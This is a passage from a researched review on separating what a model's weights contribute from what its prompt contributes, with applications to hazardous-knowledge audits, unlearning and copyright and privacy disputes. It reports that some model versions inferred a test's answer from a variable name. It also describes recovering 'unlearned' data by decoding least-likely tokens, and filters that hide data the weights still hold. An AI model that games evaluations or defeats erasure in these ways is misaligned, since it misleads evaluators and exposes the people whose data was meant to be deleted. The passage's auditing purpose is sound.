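When Islam and colleagues removed the explicit instructions and set p and c by hand, the model gave the same answer as it had with the matching instruction in 83 to 96% of cases. They also tried to reduce hallucinations, meaning content that the supplied documents don't support. Another model judged that 243 of 450 responses contained hallucinations when p and c were left unchanged. The count fell to 202 when they lowered p, 221 when they raised c, and 193 when they did both. The drop of 22 could be due to chance, but the drop of 50 is less likely to be.

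These results are causal evidence that the directions can change an answer, but weaker evidence that p and c measure each source's share of an ordinary answer. The researchers learned the directions from differences between instructions, so the directions may partly represent which source the model was told to use. The average share from stored knowledge also differed little between responses with hallucinations (54%) and those without (51%).

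In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied entropy neurons. These are single units in a layer that mainly affect how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, with little effect on the tokens' ranking. Earlier work had suggested that they also restrain copying from the prompt. Tighidet and colleagues used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the model continued with the prompt's answer, the stored one or something else. They then fixed the entropy neurons at their average values (in Phi-1.5, 12 of the 8,192 neurons in the last layer). As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons.

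The random sets make this a well-controlled causal test, but the effect was tiny. Across five models, the source of the answer changed in 0.1 to 1.0% of cases. This change was larger than the change from 98 or 99% of the random sets in three models, and from 91 or 92.5% in the other two. Most of the extra copying came from cases where the model had first given neither answer. Only Phi-1.5 and Mistral 7B switched from the stored answer to the prompt's answer more often than with random neurons. The other three models did so less often, so the evidence that these neurons favor stored knowledge over the prompt is weak.

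The size of the effect also depends on the intervention. Setting the neurons to unusually high values changed the answer's source in 99.5% of cases in Llama 3 8B but still only 1.0% in Phi-1.5. Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, can also behave inconsistently. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier findings that some heads promote the document's answer and others the stored one, but that they can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

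Two studies of models that retrieve documents used causal mediation analysis, which alters part of a model's internal state and traces the effect on the answer. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) found that a model relied more on the document than on its stored knowledge when both were available. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) found very little use of stored knowledge. These findings support the classifier's result over the subspace's, at least for factual questions with a relevant document.

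### Counting phrase pairs in the training data

If researchers can search the training data, they can also check whether a model's answers follow it. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, call this distributional memorization. They collect pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its correct answer, and count them in the training data:

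expected probability = documents containing both phrases ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

For example, if a question phrase occurs 1,000 times and 400 documents contain it together with the answer phrase, the expected probability is 0.4. The researchers compare these expected probabilities with the ones the model gives the same answer phrases, using a rank correlation. It is 1 if the pairs fall in the same order on both measures and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

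Across four tasks given to Pythia models, the correlation was strongest for trivia questions, at more than 0.35 with short phrases, and it rose with model size. It was weaker for an exam covering many subjects, especially for questions that needed reasoning, and it fell as the models grew. Translation and school math problems showed no significant correlation. Larger models also produced more translation pairs that never occurred together in the training data. Answering factual questions therefore seems to depend more on specific training text than translating or reasoning does.

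Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are only correlations. To look for a causal link, they used saved copies of the model to estimate how much training on particular documents would have improved its predictions on the test questions. The estimated influence was largest for trivia and smallest for translation. Documents with both phrases had more influence than documents with only the answer phrase. These estimates support the main finding, but they are approximations based on 50 documents per question, and the researchers did not retrain the models without those documents.

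The score describes a whole task, so it can't show whether a particular answer came from the prompt or the weights. A low score also doesn't mean that the prompt supplied the content. For example, a model translates a sentence in the prompt using an ability that comes from its weights, even if no training document contains the same pair of phrases.

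## Auditing a model for hazardous knowledge

Some knowledge, such as parts of advanced biology, has both peaceful and dangerous uses. To find out whether a model has this knowledge, testers ask it questions and score the answers. They can raise a false alarm by attributing content to the weights when the prompt supplied it. They can also give false reassurance if the weights hold the content but the prompt was too weak to bring it out or the model refused to answer. A fuller prompt makes false reassurance less likely but a false alarm more likely, so no single prompt protects against both errors.

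### Four scores instead of one

An auditor can check for both errors by giving two prompts to two models. One is the tested model, and the other is a reference model that never studied the subject. The bare prompt contains only the question, while the informative prompt adds a document about the subject. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that the test has 500 multiple-choice questions about cheese-making, each with four options, and that the document is a page from a textbook. These accuracies are illustrative:

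| | Bare prompt | Informative prompt | Gain from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 62% | 32 points |
| Tested model | 70% | 84% | 14 points |
| Gain from the weights | 40 points | 22 points | |

Given the textbook page, the tested model scores 84%, but a model that never studied cheese scores 62% with the same page. A tester who saw only the 84% might overestimate how much the tested model knows about cheese.

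The page and the training on cheese-making together add 54 points. As with the division into bits, the shares depend on the order of the comparison, so no single division is correct. Changing the weights first gives them 40 points and the prompt 14, while changing the prompt first gives it 32 points and the weights 22. Averaging the two orders gives 31 points for the weights and 23 for the prompt. Either source could have supplied 18 of the points (40 − 22), and the average gives half of these to each without showing the overlap.

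For an audit, the four scores are more useful than the average. The training adds 40 points for someone who has only the question and 22 points for someone who already has the page. An auditor can't rely on the second figure alone for reassurance, because a page that contained every answer would hide whatever the tested model had stored.

A prompt can also help without supplying content, for example by telling the model to write out what it knows before it answers. Running the same prompt on the reference model helps identify these cases. If only the tested model improves, the prompt is probably bringing out stored knowledge. If both improve, the prompt may be supplying content or making the format clearer.

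Small differences are weak evidence because, with 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The overlap combines all four scores, so its standard error is about 4 points if the errors are independent.

### What multiple-choice options give away

Even a bare prompt contains clues if it lists the possible answers. WMDP-Bio, a widely used public test, has 1,273 four-option questions on harmless knowledge related to biological threats. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50 and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing.

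O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also made a version of the test in which the model sees each option separately. They calculated the probability the model gives each answer, adjusted it for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on the full test, 65% without the guessable questions and 46% with the options scored separately.

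The lowest of these scores isn't necessarily the most accurate. A model may recognize a fact in a list that it would not produce unaided, so scoring options separately can falsely reassure auditors. Removing the guessable questions may also hide some real knowledge, since a model can sometimes tell which of four statements is true without reading the question.

### Models trained without the topic

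The same study produced unusually good reference models. Removing one document from the training data shows little when others contain the same facts, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole topic. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of 6,178 specialist terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from the final part. In a weaker version, they used a small classifier to find flagged documents from the final part that looked harmless, and put those back.

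| Training data | Full test | Without guessable questions | Options scored separately | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

When the options are scored separately, the strongly filtered model does no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, it still scores about 10 points above chance, probably because of general biology knowledge and clues in the options. To check whether the filtered models were just less used to the format, the researchers gave extra multiple-choice training to the unfiltered model and the more weakly filtered one. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them barely changed.

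However, the filter was imprecise. In tests on labeled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The filtered models were therefore trained without much ordinary biology too, which could explain part of the gap. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead, because models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. Training models large enough to show dangerous abilities was too expensive, so the study tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving related knowledge such as biology.

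O'Brien and colleagues also ran a comparison similar to the one with four scores. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A tester who supplied the abstract and saw only the filtered models' scores could easily have concluded, wrongly, that those models had the knowledge in their weights.

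Some of the models had also undergone circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. These models tended to fail even when the abstract contained the answer. A model can find an answer in a supplied text without having stored it, so this failure is a sign of suppression. Auditors can check for this by supplying a text that contains the answer. If the model still can't answer, its low score without the text is no evidence that its weights lack the knowledge.

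Another way to tell missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge is to measure how much further training a model needs before it can answer. Recovering suppressed knowledge should take less training than learning it for the first time. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites later work with the same result. It also cites a finding, from models with at most 1.8 billion weights, that filtering reduces performance on the removed topic more in larger models.

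A filtered model is also a good starting point for tracing where knowledge comes from. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for this purpose, trained the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from biology papers on the removed topic. It then estimated how much each token contributed to the model's score on the biology test. Removing the tokens with the highest estimates raised the model's error measure by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens removed at random.

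Most auditors won't have a filtered reference, because somebody has to train it from scratch. Even these small models were trained under a computing contract worth $476,000. Developers also don't always filter by hazard. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details from the training data, but left filters for individual harms to future work.

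### What unlearning leaves behind

An auditor can make a reference model with less compute by unlearning the subject from the finished model. This works only if the unlearning removes that subject and little else. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using gradient ascent (training in reverse) to unlearn passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.1% on questions about the chosen passages, but also by 3.6 percentage points on related passages and 2.9 points on unrelated ones. An auditor who used this model as a reference would therefore attribute some of the accuracy gap to the tested model's knowledge of the subject, when it came from the reference being worse in general.

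A model can also change its answers without losing the knowledge, as the compression ratio suggested for Harry Potter. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, look for the knowledge in the hidden states instead. They apply the decomposition into unique and redundant information to a model before and after unlearning, measuring information about whether a text belongs to the set the model was supposed to forget. Unlearned knowledge is the information found only in the original model's hidden states, and residual knowledge is the information found in both models' hidden states.

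To estimate residual knowledge, Goel and colleagues train two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from each model's hidden states, and push them to make the same predictions. Then

residual knowledge = uncertainty about the label − average surprisal of the correct label under the two classifiers.

If half the texts belong to the set, the uncertainty about whether a text belongs is 1 bit. If classifiers reduce the average surprisal to 0.59 bits, the residual knowledge is at least 0.41 bits, since better classifiers might find more.

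The table shows their results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had learned facts about invented authors. Forget quality is a common output-based measure of how closely the model resembles one trained without the unwanted texts. NPO and SimNPO train the model to avoid the unwanted answers, while RMU alters its hidden states.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge |
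|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 bits | 0.41 bits |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 bits | 0.26 bits |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 bits | 0.14 bits |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Retraining without the texts | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 bits |

SimNPO and RMU have almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge. In a Gemma model, NPO has better forget quality than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but leaves more than three times as much residual knowledge, so the two measures rank them in opposite order. The tiny figure for retraining is an important control, because classifiers that only picked up differences in the style of the texts would have succeeded on the retrained model too.

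The estimates are better for ranking unlearning methods than for measuring how many bits each one removed. By the paper's equations, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the total information the original model's hidden states contain about the label. That total can't depend on which unlearning method is used later, but in the table it ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU.

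Residual knowledge helps predict whether unlearning will last. Goel and colleagues found correlations between 0.45 and 0.71 when they compared it with the success of two known ways of reversing unlearning. A strong membership inference score did worse in all six comparisons, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. But the label records only whether a text was in the set to be forgotten, and a model might recognize such a text without being able to supply the facts in it. The experiments also covered only knowledge added by fine-tuning. Models usually pick up hazardous knowledge in their main training, and that knowledge may be harder to remove.

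A company can also make its system appear to have forgotten something while it keeps using the original weights. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, wanted companies to be able to prove that they had deleted a user's data. Their evidence is the gap between the original and unlearned models:

gap = average surprisal per token under the unlearned model − average surprisal per token under the original model

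If an unlearning method doesn't produce a clear gap, the model is trained further to make the gap large for the deleted texts and close to zero for the rest. When the system answers a user, the original model writes a draft, and a filter rejects any draft with too large a gap. This can prevent the service from revealing the data, but the original model hasn't unlearned it, so anyone who obtained that model's weights would obtain the data too.

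### How companies test their models

Companies take considerable care to avoid false reassurance in their published tests for biological risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people usually pick up by experience. The model got 63% right but refused to answer many of the others, at least in full. When OpenAI counted all these refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. Experts scored 80%, so whether the model beats them depends on how refusals are counted. The 90% is an upper bound, because the model may have refused some questions that it couldn't have answered anyway. For several harder tests, OpenAI also used a version of the model that hadn't been trained to refuse.

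OpenAI also tried to limit clues in the prompt by rewriting 108 published multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. For another test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories and changed several steps in any that came from a publication, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the texts. But each question describes the procedure and what went wrong, so a correct answer combines information in the prompt with general skill from the weights.

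Some clues still reached the model. One test gave it five candidate proteins but not the number that would bind to a target. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a variable name in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason.

In tests described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, experts tried to develop dangerous scenarios with a version of the model that had no safeguards, generally with access to web search. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. This scale measures what the whole system adds to what a person could already find, so it can't show whether the useful information came from the weights or from a page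 the model found online.

Another of Anthropic's tests better separates the contributions of the weights and the prompt. The model had to predict which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. The test used unpublished measurements, and the model had no internet access. In one condition it had only its own knowledge and reasoning. In others, it also received an existing protein model or a collection of protein sequences from which to train one. Anthropic counts the result as notable if the model does better without these resources than the existing protein model does alone, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did. The test compares the model's performance with and without the resources, but it doesn't include a language model of similar ability that wasn't trained on the relevant biology, so the result doesn't separate knowledge of these viruses from general skill.

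A third test, on designing RNA sequences, compared attempts with and without eight graded reports from an earlier model. Claude Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the reports, but in those attempts it also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens, which may explain part of the improvement.

A fair comparison between two models requires that both have the same access to search. OpenAI's 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card compares the agent, which can always browse the web, with a version of o3 that could also browse. o3 scored better on factual questions with browsing than without, so comparing the agent with o3's earlier scores without browsing would have credited some of the benefit of browsing to the new system.

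Outside testers sometimes evaluate the safeguards separately. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, testers first examined the model without the service's safeguards, then checked whether the protected service refused high-risk biology questions while answering harmless ones. A refusal rate measured this way describes the service and is not evidence about what the weights hold.

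### The weights or the whole system

There is a good argument for judging only how dangerous the whole system is. Harmful help is just as useful to the person who gets it whether it came from the weights or from a web page, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a document about as readily as the unfiltered one. A company that tested its model only without search could badly underestimate what its product can do. If the company runs the service itself, it should base the release decision mainly on tests of the complete system, with the tools that users will have.

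Whether a model's hazardous help comes from its weights or its prompt affects which protections will work. A company can restrict a search tool or a collection of documents to trusted users. But the model could reveal knowledge in its weights to any user, so the company has to rely on refusals and filters to prevent that. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest combining a model trained on filtered data with a restricted database that lets approved researchers use sensitive material.

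Stored knowledge matters most when a developer publishes the weights. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer no longer controls the prompts, search tools or filters used with the model. Anyone who downloads it can also train it further. The developer can decide few things other than what the weights contain at release. The same concern applies to a closed model if someone steals its weights.

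Removing knowledge from the weights gives only partial protection. In the cheese-making example, publishing the reference model instead of the tested one would lower the score from 70% to 30% for people with only the question, but from 84% to 62% for people who also have the textbook page. The benefit therefore depends on how hard the page is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could often find it without the model. Filtering should help most with scattered or hard-to-get knowledge that a model could otherwise collect during training.

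## Data leakage and disputes over who produced a copied text

A model's weights can contain other people's songs, articles and personal details as well as hazardous knowledge. If they contain a protected text, the developer may have made an unlawful copy even if no user sees it. If the text was only in the prompt, the dispute is about whoever put it there, which may be the user or the operator whose search tool retrieved it. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London disagreed on whether a model's weights were a copy of the works in its training data.

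### Nine song lyrics in Munich

*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025) is the Munich Regional Court's judgment in a case brought against two OpenAI companies by GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and music publishers in Germany. GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data of the models at issue, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

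GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot short questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, how the chorus went, and whether it could also give the first verse. The chatbot did not search the web. For GPT-4o, the lawyers used custom versions with instructions describing the chatbot as an expert who knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and in full. The outputs contained large, recognizable parts of five songs. For the other four, the matches were shorter and the outputs also contained invented lines. The match for "Männer" was four lines, or 15 words.

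OpenAI argued that its models store patterns learned from the whole training set, not particular texts, and that nobody could identify a set of numbers in the weights that represented one song. It also argued that the user alone produces an output, because the prompt determines what the model writes. It said GEMA had provoked these outputs by trying its prompts several times and setting up the "expert". OpenAI added that nearly all the outputs contained errors, so they were hallucinations and not recitations.

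To show how a user can steer a model, OpenAI gave the court a riddle of 13 questions with one-word answers. One asked for another word for "without breath", one for six times six, and one for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Strung together, the answers formed the first two lines of the chorus of "Atemlos", mixed with a few words from "36 Grad", another of the songs.

The court found that the riddle supported GEMA, because GEMA's simple questions were nothing like it. Comparison with a reference model that had never seen either song leads to the same conclusion, since such a model could solve the riddle from general knowledge but could not write the lyrics from a title. The overlap score would not have shown this difference, because the riddle shares only a few consecutive letters with its solution. The "expert" instruction contained none of the lyrics either, so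 it could help elicit them but could not have supplied them.

The court also ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the lyrics. This reasoning is weakest for the 15 words of "Männer", well short of the roughly 37 words that extraction studies often require. The title also supplies the first word of each line. Still, if each of the other 11 words has, for illustration, a surprisal of 4 bits for a model that has never seen the song, that model would write these four lines about once in 18 trillion tries. A few attempts by GEMA's lawyers could not explain the match.

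Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixing of a work that lets people perceive it, even if they need a device to do so. The court held that the weights met this definition. It compared them to an MP3 file, which discards part of the recording, and to a type of JPEG file that spreads an image's information across the file. It did not need to know where in the weights the lyrics were or how memorization works, because users could get the lyrics out. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers copies made to prepare an analysis, not whole lyrics that remain in the model.

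The court separately held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the company had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, while GEMA's questions specified none of the wording. It accepted that an operator might not be responsible if a user provokes an output. But it regarded simple prompts only as a way of proving memorization, and it held that a copy in the weights still counts as a copy if extracting it requires special knowledge. By this reasoning, an elaborate prompt could shift responsibility for an output to the user without changing the finding about the weights.

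The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, to disclose the related revenue and to pay damages. It rejected a claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in September 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

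The same regional court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, as ntv reported in *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again found copies in the model and heard some of the research on extracting training data.

### The opposite ruling in London

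A week before the first Munich judgment, the UK High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had brought it into the country. The judge disagreed, writing that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). She held that training on the photographs had changed the weights, but that the weights were only the product of learned patterns and features.

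The two rulings conflict less than they seem, because the parties argued different things. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights would have been an infringement if Stability had done it in the UK. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

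The High Court therefore did not have to decide what follows when a claimant shows that a model outputs protected works in response to simple requests. A general rule that weights store only patterns would be hard to defend for a model like Llama 3.1 70B, whose patterns were enough to reproduce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel from a few opening words. An appeal was pending in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

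### Articles supplied in the prompt

GEMA's prompts contained little more than song titles. In many of the examples in its suit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* prompted GPT-4 with the opening of an article, and GPT-4 continued it. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that the newspaper's prompts often included lengthy excerpts, and told the court the next month that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed. At that stage a US court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle what the prompts prove.

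The tests on a new novel showed that even a long excerpt hardly helps a model reproduce the next words of a text it has never seen. OpenAI's objection is therefore a weak answer to the allegation that the weights hold the article. It is a better argument about harm, because few readers who already have the first half of an article would use a chatbot to get the rest.

A search tool can also put a whole article into the prompt without the user's knowledge. This is the issue in a case that Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, brought against Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. A Budapest court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In November 2026, the adviser on the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that the Court decline to answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles,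 according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

The distinction between weights and prompt is decisive here because Like Company relies on a right that covers only the online use of press publications. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) concludes that training a model is not an online use but that retrieving an article to answer a question is. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that answers can infringe the right if they let readers skip the article, but that anyone may use the facts. If the Court follows the opinion, which does not bind it, the same paragraph could infringe this right when it comes from a retrieved page but not when it comes from the weights.

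### Erasing personal data from the weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have organizations erase their personal data in certain circumstances, but it does not mention model weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, a body made up mainly of national regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting such data from it is insignificant. Extraction tests are therefore relevant to whether the regulation applies to a model.

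The usual standard for unlearning would also work for erasure. It requires the model to predict the data no better than a model that never trained on them. A chatbot that met this standard could still guess maria.keller@tolvera.com, but would be very unlikely to produce sunbird7@tolvera.com. A demand that the chatbot never produce an address would require a filter, even if the weights held nothing about the person.

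*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides a chatbot into a step that can modify the user's input, the model, and the rule that picks each output token. An operator can hide an answer by adding an instruction to the input or by changing the output rule. Neither method alters the weights, so anyone who can run the model without these changes can recover the answer immediately.

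An output filter has the same limitation, and to block a particular address it must also store that address or a fingerprint of it. The main advantage of filters is that they work immediately and can prevent nearly all disclosures while the operator controls the service. Deleting the data from the weights is much slower. In the Munich case, OpenAI said that unlearning particular content was not possible with current research methods and that training a new model would take six months. An operator could reasonably use a filter until its next model, trained without the person's data, is ready.

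Changing the weights to make a model forget data can also leave the data recoverable. Hu and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, social insurance number and postcode, and trained a model to memorize these details. They used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of the details. One method was a form of training in reverse that also tries to preserve the model's other predictions. After this training, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by considering only letters and digits and choosing the *least* likely one at each step.

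If a postcode has a 7 in one position, training in reverse can make 7 less likely there than any of the nine wrong digits, so someone can find the correct digit by picking the least likely one. Chance cannot explain the result, since three letters and three digits allow about 17.6 million postcodes. Proper erasure must therefore leave the correct answer exactly as likely as it would be for a model never trained on it.

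Hu and colleagues measure how much an audit brings back as

recovered information = error of the unlearned model − error after the audit.

If, for example, the unlearned model gets 95% of the characters wrong and the audit reduces this to 5%, the difference is 90 percentage points. A small difference is reassuring only if the unlearned model's error was high before the audit, because a model that had forgotten nothing would also show a small difference. Even then, a better audit might recover more of the text.

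The experiment used invented details that the model had learned in fine-tuning. The auditors had the weights and knew which method the operator had used. Ordinary users of a chat service could not choose the least likely tokens. But a regulator checking an operator's claim to have erased information could reasonably demand the same access as the auditors, and anyone who downloads published weights has most of it.

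### What evidence would settle a claim

A claimant needs a record of the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions, earlier messages and retrieved pages, along with the model version and sampling settings. The operator's best argument is that a screenshot can omit text that supplied the answer. The claimant's best reply is that the operator should disclose all the text that reached the model, because only the operator can see it. GEMA weakened the operator's argument by switching off web search and documenting its instructions. Without such controls, a copied article may have come from the search tool rather than the model's weights.

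The next step is to remove from the output whatever the prompt contained, then look in the prompt for clues to the rest. A claimant's case is strongest when the prompt, like GEMA's, names a work but contains almost none of its wording. An operator's case is strongest when the prompt works like the riddle, or when the target is personal information that a model could guess, as turned out to be true of many apparent leaks of email addresses and phone numbers.

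The claimant can test whether the clues in the prompts were enough to produce the text by giving the same prompts to an open model trained before the text existed. If that model fails, the operator can object that it is weaker than the operator's own model, and that the operator's model may have learned the wording from quotations on other websites. The first objection is serious, but the operator is best placed to resolve it by testing one of its own earlier models. The second doesn't show that the weights lack the text, though it may matter if the claim is about copying from a particular website.

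Operators often object to the number of attempts, and how much it matters depends on the target. If the comparison model gives the target a surprisal of S bits after the prompt, the chance of at least one accidental match in n attempts is at most n × 2^(−S). Each doubling of the number of attempts therefore cancels one bit of evidence. The surprisals of the two addresses, the song lines and the news passage are illustrative:

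| Target | Surprisal for a model that never saw it | Chance of an accidental match in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| maria.keller@tolvera.com | 3 bits | Practically certain |
| The last four digits of a phone number | 13.3 bits | 63% |
| sunbird7@tolvera.com | 40 bits | 1 in 110 million |
| Four lines of "Männer" | 44 bits | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| 100 tokens of a news article | 300 bits | 1 in 10^86 |

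Tens of thousands of attempts therefore make chance a strong defense when the copied text is four digits, but almost no defense when it is a long passage. A claimant should still record every attempt, including failures, because a court may also want to know how often the model produces the text.

How often prompts reproduce the text matters most for responsibility and damages. GEMA had further outputs for all nine songs from similarly simple questions, which made it hard to dismiss the first ones as accidents. An operator's best argument is that ordinary users almost never see the text. If 1,000 independent requests typical of real use produce no match, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. But a low rate is weak evidence about what the weights contain, since refusals and filters can also lower it.

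Claimants also have to collect this evidence early. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its chatbot in Germany in April 2025, more than six months before the judgment, and Stability blocked Getty's prompts during the case. Nobody can repeat the original test unless the operator keeps the old weights and gives an independent expert access to them.
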